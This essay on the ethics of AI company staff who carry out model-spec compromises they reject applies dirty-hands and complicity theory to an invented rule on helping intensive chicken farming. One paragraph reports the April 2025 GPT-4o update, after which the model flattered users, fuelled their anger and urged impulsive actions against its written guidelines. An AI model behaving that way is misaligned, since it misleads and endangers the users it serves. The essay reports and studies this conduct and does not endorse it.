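# Carrying out AI value compromises one believes wrong: dirty hands, complicity and integrity for AI staff

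## How AI staff come to carry out moral decisions they reject

Companies that build AI models have to decide how those models respond to requests about morally disputed subjects, such as abortion, drug use or the treatment of animals. No answer will suit everyone, so a company often settles on a moral compromise, which the parties accept although each considers it morally worse than the answer they think right. Other people then have to turn the compromise into the model's behaviour. Policy staff write it down as a rule, raters score or compare the model's answers using written guidelines, and engineers train the model on those scores. Each of these people is an implementer, someone who carries out a value decision in an AI system without having the final say over it.

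Some people who implement a decision believe it is wrong. Philosophers have long argued about what people in that position may do, mostly with politicians, soldiers, officials and doctors in mind. In AI work, many people implement a decision in stages, and a person at one stage may never see what others do with their work at the next, so it helps to know what each stage involves.

### From a written rule to a model's answers

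A model specification is a company's written account of how its AI model should behave. OpenAI's Model Spec is a well-documented example. *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024) presented the first draft as guidelines for researchers and "AI trainers" who work on reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's judgments of answers to guide a model's training. OpenAI has revised it several times since. The revision announced on October 29, 2026, in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, reorganised the guidance around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care.

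Few people would object to any of the five values. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, however, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) points out that they often conflict, and complains that many of the new worked examples have obvious answers and give little help with difficult cases. The values are also broad. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), care includes attending to the circumstances of those affected, but that phrase alone does not settle whether those affected include hens.

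According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), anyone at the company can comment on the document or propose a change, dozens of people have contributed text, and a broad group from different departments approves the final version. OpenAI calls much of the writing "translation", in which writers make existing work on behaviour, safety and policy simpler and more consistent. A policy writer can therefore write a sentence that records someone else's decision.

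Most of what AI staff write consists of defaults. A default is the model's starting point, which users and developers can change, whereas a small set of hard rules binds everyone. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that the October revision keeps this arrangement, with firm limits only where people need protection. Most users never change the defaults, so a contested moral choice written as a default still shapes many conversations.

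The public sometimes has a part in the writing too. For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), researchers asked about 1,000 people in 19 countries to rank four possible answers to each of a series of prompts, chosen because people might reasonably disagree about the best reply. A model ranked the same answers according to the Spec. The two rankings agreed about 80% of the time, and the disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The researchers turned some of these disagreements into proposed changes to the Spec. After internal review, the company adopted some proposals, deferred others and rejected the rest for reasons of principle or feasibility. It did not take the final proposals back to the participants.

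Next, raters apply the rule to particular answers. Typically a rater sees a user's request with two candidate answers and marks the better one. In *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) give the example of a user who feels tired and has trouble concentrating. The principles call for accuracy, referral to experts and easing the user's anxiety, and the rater's choice depends on which comes first. Buyl and colleagues examined two datasets of such comparisons and found that raters had wide latitude and often used it arbitrarily.

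Razeghi (2026), in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, adds that a label of "better" doesn't by itself show which principle the rater put first, and concludes that raters hold the real decision-making power. Raters plainly do more than apply rules mechanically, but this conclusion seems too strong. The company writes their instructions, chooses the tie-breaking rules and decides how to combine the labels, and Razeghi lists all of these as places where judgment enters.

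AI models now do much of this rating, and they disagree as well. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, gave three models the complete Model Spec of the time and asked them whether various answers complied with it. Any two of the three agreed in only about 70% of cases. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is complete, was 0.42. Zhang and colleagues built their scenarios to force trade-offs between values, so agreement on everyday requests is presumably higher. But a moral compromise is also a trade-off between values, so the low figure is probably more relevant here.

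Engineers then turn the labels into training. In the common method they first fit a reward model, a second model that gives each answer a number for its quality. Buyl and colleagues set out the usual formula for the probability that a rater prefers answer y₁ to answer y₀ when the request is x:

P(y₁ ≻ y₀ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₀))

Here r is the reward model's score, and σ is the logistic function, which converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of one half, and a 2-point lead gives about 88%. The engineers adjust r until these probabilities fit the raters' choices as well as possible. They then train the language model to produce high-scoring answers while staying close to a reference version of itself, so a preference that raters expressed about a sample of answers becomes a tendency in all the model's answers.

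In practice, several signals compete during training. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists correctness, helpfulness, safety, fit with the Model Spec and users' approval, and the relative weights of these signals shape the resulting model. Badly chosen weights can produce a model that breaks a written rule. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and among other changes added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main signal, which had been holding flattery in check. The updated model flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged them into impulsive actions, although OpenAI had explicitly discouraged such behaviour in the Model Spec.

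Testers check whether the model follows the Spec. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, describe a set of 596 test prompts, each with a short, researcher-reviewed note on what counts as following the Spec in that case. A grading model scores each answer five times on a scale from 1 to 7, and the answer passes if the median score is 6 or 7. GPT-4o passed 72% of the time, and GPT-5 Thinking, the best of the six models tested, passed 89% of the time. Guo and Wolfe warn against taking the absolute figures too seriously, since they did not weight the prompts by importance or by how often such requests occur. The scores also measure whether the model follows a rule without testing whether the rule is right, so someone who rejects the rule may consider a higher score worse.

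Testers also lack the final say. Before the GPT-4o launch, some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off. The company released it anyway because it had scored well and trial users had liked it, then began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI has since called the launch the wrong decision and promised to give testers' judgments more weight.

The stages also follow different schedules. OpenAI usually aims to write the Spec up to three months ahead of its models' behavior, and according to *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning* (2026), it is unknown which version was used to train a given model. A policy writer may therefore wait months for a sentence to take effect and never be sure that it did.

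### What a member of staff may reject

An implementer who says "this is wrong" may be objecting to the content of the rule, to the way the company decided on it, or to the company's whole enterprise. People often confuse these objections, which call for different responses.

Someone who objects to a rule's content thinks that a model which follows the rule perfectly will treat somebody badly or help a user do so. Changing the rule would answer the objection, no matter who changed it or how.

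An employee may object to how a rule was decided without objecting to the rule itself. In its 2025 consultation, OpenAI selected the prompts, required participants to read English and kept the final choice for itself, and it acknowledges that such a heavily automated process may lack legitimacy. An employee could find the resulting changes sensible and still think the company had no right to decide on them that way. An employee may also believe that the company consulted widely and listened honestly but reached a bad answer, which is the philosophically harder case.

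Staff who reject the enterprise think the company should not be building these systems, or should be building them in a very different way. Rewriting a rule about tobacco or chickens will not satisfy them. Most public resignations from AI companies concern objections of this sort, and leaving is at least a proportionate response to them. A more common position, and a harder one to think about, is that of staff who find the company's work worthwhile on the whole, or at least tolerable, but believe that one piece of it assigned to them is wrong. If they followed advice to resign, they would give up a great deal that they do not object to.

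### An invented example: the farming rule

In this invented example, a company offers a general-purpose assistant that farmers use to plan buildings, feed and costs. Some of the plans are for intensive farms, which keep large numbers of animals indoors at high density. The company consults the public about this. Some participants want the assistant to refuse, or at least to raise the animals' suffering every time. Others want it to help as it would any lawful business, without mentioning suffering. As a compromise, the company decides that the assistant will help with intensive animal farming and will mention animal suffering only when the user asks.

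A policy writer has to draft the rule and supply examples. In the approved example, a user wants a plan for a shed to house 30,000 chickens, and the assistant provides one with dimensions, ventilation and a budget. In the example of a violation, the assistant opens with a paragraph on lameness in fast-growing birds. The policy writer thinks the approved answer assists cruelty.

A rater who thinks so too is comparing two equally competent shed plans, one of which includes an unrequested warning about the birds' welfare. Under the guidelines, the plan without the warning is the better answer, so the rater has to mark it as better.

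An engineer has the opposite objection. When a user does ask whether the birds suffer, the assistant explains at some length that they do, and why. The engineer considers these answers a lecture to people trying to earn a living, but has to train the model to give them.

Including the engineer keeps the example from becoming an argument about animals. If the strength of the rater's conviction entitles the rater to refuse, an equally strong conviction entitles the engineer to refuse too. Excusing only the rater would require arguing that the rater is right about chickens, which is the question the company could not get agreement on.

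The rule closely resembles a real OpenAI principle that a model should not be judgmental. OpenAI illustrates the principle with a request for help with a business plan for a tobacco company. The compliant answer supplies the plan, while the violating answer begins with ethical questions for the user to consider. Many of the people tobacco harms are adults who chose to smoke, whereas the chickens made no such choice. Because the chickens also could not take part in the consultation, the rater could object to how the rule was decided as well as to its content.

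It is also unclear how far these three are parties to the compromise. The policy writer may have argued in the meetings, lost, and agreed to go along. The rater, who perhaps works for a contractor, may have learned of the rule from the guidelines, and has agreed to do a job more than to accept the compromise.

The main reason to doubt that the policy writer and the rater may permissibly take part is complicity, which is responsibility for contributing to, or joining in, a wrong committed mainly by someone else. If the shed plans are wrong, the main wrongdoer is the company or the farmer, but the policy writer drafted the rule and the rater helped to teach it. Even if taking part is justified, it may leave a person with dirty hands, meaning that they do what is justified overall but still wrong somebody by doing it. The policy writer might reasonably conclude that it is best to stay and draft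 the least bad version of the rule, and that doing so still wrongs the chickens.

The objection that AI staff owe when they reject a moral decision could be a remark to a manager, a written dissent, or an open refusal, which means declining the task and saying so. A rater who silently marks answers with warnings as better, against the company's guidelines, is doing something different, because the company will train its model on labels it wrongly believes follow those guidelines.

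This work can compromise the integrity of the staff who do it. Integrity means holding to the commitments that make a person who they are, in action as well as in belief. A rater who gave up meat twenty years ago, and who now spends the working day marking the shed plan that omits the warning as the better one, still holds the belief but does not act on it at work.

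## The view that taking part can be justified and still wrong someone

The policy writer drafts the least bad version of the farming rule and believes that doing so still wrongs the chickens. Many philosophers consider this view incoherent. They would say that if drafting the rule really is the best thing she can do, she wrongs nobody by doing it. Walzer (1973), in *Political Action*, gave the best-known defence of her view, though he was writing about politicians. He took the phrase "dirty hands" from a play by Jean-Paul Sartre in which a Communist leader asks whether anyone can govern innocently, which Walzer thought impossible.

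### Walzer's two politicians

Walzer argues mainly from two invented cases. In one, a decent candidate can win an important election only by making a deal with a dishonest ward boss (a local political organiser), who wants a say in school construction contracts. The candidate hesitates, perhaps for good reasons. Some supporters back him because they believe he doesn't make such deals. He may suspect that he wants the office more than the good he could do in it, or he may think the deal dishonest. Walzer expects us to hope that he makes the deal anyway if enough is at stake, and to want the person who makes it to have these scruples.

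In the other, harsher case, a politician wins office by promising to end a colonial war he has always opposed, and travels to the colony to negotiate. Rebels there have hidden bombs in apartment buildings, set to go off within a day, and a captured rebel leader probably knows where they are. The politician believes that torture is always wrong, but he orders the leader tortured to save the people in the buildings.

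Walzer holds that both men do the right thing overall and that both are guilty of a wrong. Augustine thought that a soldier in a just war should be sad about killing but did no wrong. Walzer thinks torture is different because the rule against it still holds while the politician breaks it. A good politician will therefore believe, correctly, that he is guilty. If he refused, he would stay innocent of torture but fail in the duties of his office, and people might die.

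Both men chose careers in which such dilemmas were likely. Walzer points this out, and says that we can't learn anything from his cases about people who merely fall into the dilemma. He adds that the rest of us probably have a right to avoid positions where we might have to do terrible things. AI staff are somewhere in between. Someone who takes a job writing rules on disputed subjects can expect to write some that she dislikes, whereas a rater who signed up to compare answers may not have expected the work to involve questions about chickens.

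### What should follow a justified wrong

Walzer found three accounts of this in earlier writers and thought each of them partly right. Machiavelli told rulers that they had to learn how not to be good. As Walzer reads him, cruelty stays bad even when it works, but a ruler who succeeds wins glory and people forget his crimes. Machiavelli doesn't say how such a ruler should feel about himself, but the sociologist Max Weber does. Weber's politician knowingly gives up his soul to do good, and suffers for it ever after. Walzer values the self-knowledge but distrusts the suffering, because a man who suffers in private decides for himself how much is enough, and nobody else can tell whether he has suffered that much.

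Walzer prefers the view in Albert Camus's play *The Just Assassins*, in which Russian revolutionaries kill and then accept execution. He takes from it a more moderate idea, that a specific wrong calls for a specific penalty, after which the person's hands are about as clean as they can be. This resembles civil disobedience, in which people break a law for moral reasons and accept the punishment. Walzer admits that nobody has the authority to punish a politician who broke a moral rule for good reasons. He still prefers this view because working out a fitting penalty makes people look closely at the wrong.

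Not everyone agrees that anything painful should follow. Tillyris, in *Dirty Hands and Suffering*, argues that a politician who calmly accepts having dirty hands is not a worse politician for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Dirty Hands* reports the further objection that if the politician had to act as he did, and the rest of us wanted him to, then punishing him is unfair and rather hypocritical. This seems right about punishment, but it has less force against an apology or an effort at repair, which we often expect from people we don't blame at all.

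### When hands are really dirty

An act is a true case of dirty hands only if it does a real wrong to someone, the person has no clean alternative, and the good at stake is weighty.

How weighty is disputed, and Walzer himself changed his mind. In later work on war, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, he came close to reserving dirty hands for a "supreme emergency", when a whole community's survival is at stake. His main example was the British bombing of German cities early in the Second World War. No rule about farm planning comes near that, so on this later view nobody who writes rules for an AI model has dirty hands. But the deal over school contracts didn't come near it either. A threshold that high makes sense for the deliberate killing of thousands of innocent people, but much less sense for smaller wrongs, which a smaller good could be enough to justify.

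With a lower threshold, though, people may call every unpleasant task dirty. The encyclopedia describes a politician who gives a ministry to a competent coalition partner instead of a better-qualified colleague. The colleague is disappointed, but the politician hasn't done anything immoral.

Hall (2022), in *Political Compromise and Dirty Hands*, argues that a decision that is justified overall dirties a person's hands only if someone still has a legitimate complaint against them. Hall concludes that compromising on a matter of principle does not by itself dirty anyone's hands. One of his examples is a politician who wants to protect all university funding but accepts a deal that saves the sciences at the expense of the humanities, because every realistic alternative is worse. She may regret it, but she did what she could for the people she represents. By contrast, when candidates publicly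 pledge to vote against a measure and then vote for it as part of a coalition deal, their voters have a legitimate complaint because they relied on the pledge, even if the deal was worth making.

Hall thinks political compromises are usually dirty because of how people negotiate them. A representative may let down the people she speaks for by being open and accommodating, or wrong the other side by bluffing and holding out. Something similar could happen inside an AI company. A policy writer who exaggerated the likely public outcry during the meetings has wronged the colleagues she misled, whatever the final rule says about chickens.

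### The charge of contradiction

Walzer was replying partly to the philosopher Richard Brandt, who thought that careful enough reasoning would always show either that one course of action was right or that the choice didn't matter. Either way, a person who chose well would have done no wrong. Nielsen later made the same charge and, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, called dirty hands a conceptual confusion. In his view, someone who faces two evils should choose the lesser, and she may well feel guilty afterwards without being guilty.

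Walzer answers partly by looking at how people defend themselves. When Hamlet says "I must be cruel only to be kind", he justifies himself but still calls himself cruel. Walzer also considers R. M. Hare's suggestion that guilt is useful because people who feel it are slower to break good rules. He replies that someone who fully accepted this would stop feeling guilty, since she would believe she had done nothing wrong. These are good observations about how people talk and feel, but Nielsen could accept all of them and still say that people are mistaken.

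A better reply is that "right" and "wrong" apply to different questions here. The politician needs a single answer, all things considered, about what to do, but the tortured man can still have a complaint against the politician even though he chose well. Hall draws this point from the philosopher Bernard Williams, who thought it patronising to tell people injured by a good decision that they are too closely involved to see the whole picture. Their complaint is part of the moral remainder, which is whatever is still owed or rightly felt after a justified act that wronged someone.

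This removes the contradiction, but it doesn't establish everything Walzer wanted. Suppose a woman misses a meeting she promised to attend because she is driving an injured stranger to hospital. She owes the person who waited an explanation, but hardly anyone would call her guilty. Williams described a lorry driver who kills a child through no fault of his own and rightly feels something a bystander would not. Williams called this feeling agent-regret, and it doesn't require guilt either. Robert Nozick, whom Walzer cites, wrote of a duty to make reparations after breaking a rule for good reasons, and didn't call that guilt.

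So a person can owe something for a justified act without being guilty. Hall thinks regret is too weak a response to the gravest cases, because the victim's complaint is against the person who decided. That is convincing about torture, but with lesser wrongs it can be hard to tell whether someone who owes repair is guilty or innocent, and both may have to do much the same things.

*Seductions of Power* argues that using the theory of dirty hands to guide action is likely to encourage political irresponsibility. Something similar could happen at an AI company, where an employee who admires her own willingness to do hard things for a good cause may stop checking whether they are necessary.

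### People who did not make the decision

Walzer's politician gives the order, and Walzer says nothing about the person who carries it out. He does discuss firing squads, some of which load a few rifles with blanks so that no member knows whether he fired a fatal shot. If the execution is right, Walzer thinks this is a kindness, because it spares innocent men a sense of guilt. But suppose one man believes the execution is wrong and takes part anyway, for some overriding reason. Walzer says that if the blanks comfort him, his objection was never morally serious.

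Policy writers and raters may never learn what a particular sentence or label changed in the model. Their uncertainty resembles that of a firing squad whose members know that some rifles hold blanks, though nobody designed AI training to create it. It may make the work easier to bear, but it gives them no reason to think better of the rule.

Uncertainty about who did what also makes it hard to assign responsibility. Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, called this the problem of many hands, which arises in government because so many officials contribute to its decisions. He thought it was a mistake to blame only the person at the top or only the organisation. In his view, individuals are responsible if their actions helped cause the outcome and they did not act in ignorance or under compulsion.

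In *Designing Responsibility* (2017), Thompson applies these criteria strictly. Officials who claim that they had no choice usually mean that they didn't choose their options. He compares them to Aristotle's sea captain, who must throw the cargo overboard or lose the ship, but still chooses between the two. Ignorance doesn't excuse officials who should have known that a certain kind of mistake was likely. Thompson also recommends describing outcomes precisely. In the AI company's case, one particular writer supplied the approved example with 30,000 chickens in it, though nobody there is responsible for intensive farming.

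Thompson gives even low-level bureaucrats some responsibility for an institution's failings, and judges them by what an average bureaucrat could have accomplished in the circumstances, according to a review of one of his books in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews (*Restoring Responsibility*). Nick (2019) argues that many of the officials around a political leader also get dirty hands.

But a person can be partly responsible for a wrong without having dirty hands in Walzer's sense, which also requires a weighty good that justifies the act. The policy writer might point to a better rule than the company would otherwise have had. A rater's inability to afford losing the job may well excuse the work, but it doesn't justify it in Walzer's sense, just as the candidate's salary could not have justified his deal.

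Some philosophers avoid the paradox by assigning responsibility to the people in whose name someone acts. On their account, dirty hands are the discomfort people feel when they have authority to act for others and must do something morally correct but distasteful. This account would fit an employee who accepts the farming rule and merely hates writing it. The policy writer, however, thinks the approved answer assists cruelty, so she disputes the account's assumption that the act is morally correct. Authority also has limits. In the encyclopedia's example, a person who authorises a debt collector has not authorised torture, even if nothing else would recover the money.

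Another account starts from the fact that people in a democracy share power with their opponents. Laws outlast the parties that passed them, and a minister may have to faithfully administer a law he condemns. His hands feel dirty because his own convictions conflict with what he must say on behalf of the whole society. A policy writer is in a similar position when she writes "the assistant should", because the sentence states the company's view whether or not she shares it. The account describes her discomfort well, but it justifies the minister's conduct better than hers. He speaks for a society whose members have to live under one set of laws, while the company speaks only for itself and could have decided to leave farm planning alone.

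Some ethicists who study AI have described their own choice as a dirty hands problem. They think large technology companies do serious harm, and they must decide whether to work with them or stay outside. Insiders can talk directly to people with the power to change things. But they may also make the company look more responsible than it is, which critics call ethics-washing, and they can end up working on minor technical problems. Outsiders can propose larger changes, but they may find that nobody listens, and even academic researchers often take money from the same companies. Timnit Gebru, who has tried both, worked on AI ethics at Google, left in a dispute over a paper on the dangers of large language models, and then founded an independent research institute.

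The ethicists who set out this dilemma recommend combining inside and outside work, and they want much stronger government regulation. They also suggest that insiders imagine how the company would react if they reported a problem, first internally and then in public. This exercise is probably worth trying for anyone considering staying at an AI company to have influence. Still, the dilemma is largely about strategy, and it concerns the whole enterprise more than any one task. An ethicist whose job is to point out a company's harms may wrong nobody by doing it. It is harder for the policy writer to say the same, because her job is to write the rule she objects to.

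### The farming rule

On Hall's account, the policy writer has dirty hands only if somebody has a legitimate complaint against her. Her dislike of the rule, however strong, doesn't settle this. If chickens have no moral claims, or if keeping them in such sheds violates none, she has done an unpleasant job but wronged nobody, like a member of a firing squad who feels guilty about a just execution.

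The engineer, who objects to the assistant's long answers about suffering, may feel just as strongly but has a weaker case. The farmer asked, and at worst he gets a long answer, so it is hard to see what serious complaint he could have. This view therefore gives equally strong convictions different weight, which seems correct because whether an act wrongs someone doesn't depend on how the person doing it feels. But it also means that nobody can apply the view to this rule without first taking a position on the moral status of chickens.

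Suppose that intensive farming does wrong the chickens. The farmer builds the shed and puts the birds in it, so perhaps the policy writer only contributes to a wrong that someone else commits. The encyclopedia discusses a comparable case from the political theorist Jennifer Rubenstein, in which warring factions exploit the food and medicine that aid agencies provide in refugee camps. Rubenstein says that such agencies have "spattered" hands, since others do the harm and the agencies don't intend it. The policy writer is more closely involved, because the approved example exists so that the assistant will help to build the shed, and nobody is misusing the shed plan.

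She also needs to have no clean alternative, but she could decline the task openly or ask for another one. If a colleague would then write the same sentence, the chickens gain nothing from her taking part, and she can't say she did wrong for their benefit. But suppose she has good reason to expect that, without her, the company would drop the part of the rule that lets the assistant discuss suffering when a user asks. Refusing would then be worse for the chickens, and her position would be much closer to that of Walzer's candidate. How close depends on how much good that part of the rule does. She should try to find out how many farmers ask, because if hardly any do, it protects very few birds.

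If all this holds, she owes something to the chickens. They can't understand an apology, and chickens raised for meat usually live for only a few weeks, so any repair will mostly have to benefit other birds. She could put her objection in writing and, at the next revision, present evidence about how farmers use the assistant. She could also propose that the assistant's standard shed plans include better ventilation and more space wherever the budget allows, which the rule doesn't forbid. According to the encyclopedia, a politician who inherits an unjust war and continues it briefly to end it well must do something similar. The appeal to necessity is unconvincing unless the politician also tries to change the circumstances that made continuing the war necessary.

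She owes people less. The participants who wanted the assistant to refuse have no complaint against her merely because they lost the argument. They would have one if she had promised them a refusal and then drafted the opposite. If she agreed to the compromise in the meetings, she owes her colleagues a clear and faithful draft. Writing a deliberately vague sentence in the hope that it would fail in training would wrong them and do the chickens little good.

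Most of these duties remain even if Nielsen is right that the employee is not guilty of anything. The encyclopedia suggests that citizens who opposed a government's wrong, and bear no guilt for it, may still have a special responsibility to criticise it and help repair the damage. An employee who argued against the rule and then drafted it has at least as much reason to do both. Feeling bad about it, like the suffering of Weber's politician, does not help anyone by itself.

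She would also have to reconsider her decision as things change. If the company later removes the part of the rule that she stayed to protect, her hands would be dirty only in the ordinary sense, because she would be helping to do a wrong without the good that once justified her drafting.

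## The view that responsibility grows with one's contribution

The idea of dirty hands lets the policy writer describe a justified wrong, but it doesn't help much in comparing her with the rater or the engineer. All three help to produce the shed plans, yet most people would still say that the writer, who drafted the rule, is more responsible than a rater who marked a few dozen pairs of answers. Chiara Lepora, a doctor with Médecins Sans Frontières, and Robert Goodin, a philosopher, try to explain why in *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013). The book opens with a young soldier in a war-torn country asking Lepora whether he should use a condom when he rapes someone. She said yes, since that would at least spare the victim an infection or a pregnancy, and then wondered whether her answer had made her complicit.

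### Having a case to answer

Lepora and Goodin set three conditions for complicity. A person must contribute to someone else's wrong, and not by accident or against her will. She must know that she is contributing, or be at fault for not knowing. She must also know that the other person's act is wrong, or be at fault for not knowing. She is not at fault for her ignorance if she could not have found out.

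Someone who meets these conditions has "a case to answer", meaning that she owes a justification, though she may have a good one. In a review of the book, *On Complicity and Compromise*, Slim (2014) calls this threshold very minimalist and explains that Lepora and Goodin hope people will notice their complicity early, before they are too committed to change course. At an AI company, the threshold would include nearly everyone who knowingly works on the farming rule, and possibly the person who runs the payroll. Crossing it doesn't settle how much blame anyone deserves, and the payroll clerk could probably justify her work briefly.

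Like the theory of dirty hands, this account applies to the farming rule only if intensive farming really does wrong the chickens.

Contributing to a wrong is also different from taking part in it. A person who gives money to a Boy Scout at the door contributes to the troop's project without joining the troop. People whose own acts make up the wrong are co-principals, which is worse than being complicit. The philosopher Christopher Kutz puts the intention to take part at the centre of complicity, and Lepora and Goodin criticise him for blurring this distinction.

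A contributor can also be complicit without sharing the wrongdoer's aim. In an example from Lepora and Goodin, a wife drugs her husband so that she can meet her lover, and a doctor prescribes the drugs for a huge fee. The doctor is complicit even though he doesn't care about the affair and would be delighted if she lost the prescription and had to pay for another. Similarly, the policy writer doesn't fall below the threshold just because she wants no sheds built.

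The policy writer is only a contributor if the wrong is the farmer's treatment of the birds, but if the wrong is the company's decision to offer such help, her drafting is arguably part of it. *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, a summary of the theory, draws a similar line between two kinds of technical work. A researcher who improves a facial recognition algorithm contributes to whatever harm others later do with it, while consultants who customise and install a tracking database for an oppressive regime are co-principals. Like the consultants' work, the policy writer's approved example adapts a tool to the job, but the farmer decides whether to build. Since she objects to what happens to the birds, it is simplest to treat the farmer as the main wrongdoer.

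### How contributions differ

Lepora and Goodin first ask how essential a contribution is. A contribution is definitely essential if every way the wrong might happen requires it, and potentially essential if only some of them do. A back-up assassin's contribution is potentially essential, because the first assassin's gun might jam.

Centrality is the degree to which a wrong depends on a contribution. To calculate it, one lists the ways the wrong might come about, weights each by its probability, and finds the share of the total probability that depends on the contribution. Suppose, with invented figures, that a farmer has a 30% chance of getting a shed plan from the assistant, a 50% chance of getting it from a building firm and a 20% chance of copying a neighbour's. The assistant's help is necessary only in the first case, so its centrality is 0.3, before any adjustment for how much of the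 plan it supplies. The policy writer's centrality is lower still if a colleague would have written the same rule.

On this view, a person's contribution is judged by what she could have expected when she acted. If four marksmen in a firing squad hit the prisoner at the same moment, none of them made a difference to his death, but each shot was potentially essential because the other rifles might have jammed. For the same reason, the policy writer can't reduce her contribution by never finding out what the sentence she wrote did.

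Proximity is a contribution's place in the chain of causes. The ratings, the training, the tests, the farmer's request and the farmer's decision to build all come after the policy writer's sentence, and any of these might go another way. The engineer's work comes later, so fewer steps separate it from the shed. An early contribution can still matter a great deal if it is irreversible and locks in what follows. The company can revise a rule or retrain a model fairly easily, but a shed may stand for decades. In a short summary of the book for the *Journal of Medical Ethics*, Lepora and Goodin also mention frequency, which matters most for the rater, who may apply the rule every working day, while the policy writer drafts it once.

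An act that comes after a wrong can still contribute to the next one, for instance when someone condones what happened and so helps a practice continue. Testers who give the model a high score for following the farming rule may contribute in this way.

Lepora and Goodin also distinguish plan-makers from plan-takers. One scientist may help conceive a nuclear bomb, while another does technical work on it to someone else's specification, purely for pay. Both are complicit, but in very different roles. Some plan-takers adopt the plan as their own, watch what the others are doing and try to make it work. Others grudgingly accept it and do exactly what it says, even when they can see that doing so won't achieve the plan's purpose.

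The rater follows a plan that the policy writer helped to make, unless the writer only recorded what others had decided. This view is awkward for staff who object, because it makes a rater who notices a gap in the guidelines and keeps quiet less complicit than one who points it out. That may be correct about the wrong done to the chickens, but it leaves open what the rater owes the employer.

### The formula

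Lepora and Goodin make blame for a complicit act depend on the badness of the main wrong, the person's responsibility for contributing, the size of the contribution, and the extent to which she shares the wrongdoer's purpose. In the symbols that *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity* uses:

CB = (RF × BF × CF) + (RF × SP)

- CB is complicit blameworthiness. It is pro tanto, which means that it counts against the person as far as it goes, before anyone considers what she achieved.
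- RF is the responsibility factor. It depends on V (voluntariness), Kc (knowledge of the contribution) and Kw (knowledge that the main act is wrong). If any of these is missing, RF is zero.
- BF is the badness factor, the moral badness of the main wrong.
- CF is the contribution factor. It depends on C (centrality, including essentiality), Prox (proximity), Rvse (reversibility), Temp (temporality), Pr (planning role) and Resp (responsiveness to the plan).
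- SP is shared purpose: how far the person's purposes overlap with the wrongdoer's, how strong they are, and how much they guide what she does.

Responsibility is a factor in both halves of the formula, so a person who bears none is not to blame. For example, a bank teller who opens the vault at gunpoint is complicit in the robbery but blameless. A person can, however, be to blame without sharing the wrongdoer's purpose at all.

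The formula measures how bad the wrong is, not how bad the wrongdoer is, so an accomplice can be more to blame than the person who commits the wrong. Suppose Sam threatens to kill Jim's wife unless Jim shoots a woman, and Jim shoots her. Jim has done the worse thing, but he acted under duress, so Sam is more to blame even though he was only an accomplice. Similarly, a manager who bullies a frightened contractor may be more to blame for the contractor's labels than the contractor is.

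This also partly answers a worry French (2016) raises in *Complicity* about using the concept to hold one person accountable for what another did. For Lepora and Goodin, each person is to blame for the wrong through their own act, so nobody bears anyone else's guilt.

### The farming rule in numbers

Every number below is invented. Responsibility and contribution are scored from 0 to 1, and badness and shared purpose from 0 to 10. Suppose keeping birds in such sheds is a serious wrong, with a badness of 6.

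| Person and main wrong | RF | BF | CF | SP | CB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy writer, sheds | 0.9 | 6 | 0.4 | 0 | 2.16 |
| Rater, sheds | 0.5 | 6 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.15 |
| Engineer, sheds | 0.6 | 6 | 0.5 | 2 | 3.00 |
| Engineer, long answers about suffering | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.23 |

The policy writer understands what the rule is for and could ask for other work, so her responsibility is high. The rater, who needs the job and sees little of the labels' effects, has less responsibility. The rater's 0.05 covers all the farm comparisons the rater ever makes, and a single label would score far less.

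The engineer trains the model to give long answers, which the engineer dislikes, but these wrong the farmers very slightly, if at all. The engineer also trains it to produce shed plans, sees nothing wrong with that, and is glad to help farmers earn a living. On these figures, the engineer is more to blame for the sheds than the policy writer, who hates them. Lepora and Goodin would accept this kind of result, since they think contributors who approve of a wrong are worse than reluctant ones.

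However, the engineer's score depends heavily on responsibility. Setting RF at 0.6 means assuming that the engineer should have realised the sheds were wrong, perhaps because participants in the consultation argued at length that they were. If the engineer made an innocent mistake, Kw is missing, so RF falls to zero and the blame falls from 3.00 to zero. This is uncomfortable when thoughtful people disagree about the moral question.

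The policy writer's score depends most on badness. Halving any of her three non-zero inputs would halve the score, so each input's influence depends on how far it could reasonably vary. Her responsibility can hardly be below 0.7, so it can move the score only between 1.68 and 2.40. A contribution between 0.1 and 0.6 would give a score between 0.54 and 3.24. The company held a consultation on badness but failed to settle it. Badness could be 0, if chickens have no moral claims, or close to 10, if intensive farming is among the worst things people do, which would give a score between 0 and about 3.6.

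The badness of the wrong doesn't affect a comparison between the policy writer and the rater, because both contribute to the same wrong. The policy writer's score is about fourteen times the rater's however bad the sheds are, mostly because her contribution is larger.

### Wrong in itself and right on balance

This does not settle whether the policy writer should draft the rule. Lepora and Goodin hold that complicity counts against an act even when it is the best act available. Their main example is the refugee camps around Rwanda after the genocide of 1994. The army that had carried out the killing took control of the camps, sheltered behind the civilians in them and stole aid. Relief agencies knew that by feeding and treating people in desperate need, they were also strengthening the killers.

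Lepora and Goodin conclude that the agencies were right to give medical and logistical help at the height of a cholera epidemic, though it made them complicit, and that they had no duty to withhold it to preserve their own moral integrity. An agency should stay out if its complicity would do more harm than its aid does good. Some contributions also seem much easier to avoid than others. For example, the UN's refugee agency let militia leaders draw up the food distribution lists, which made the food easy to steal.

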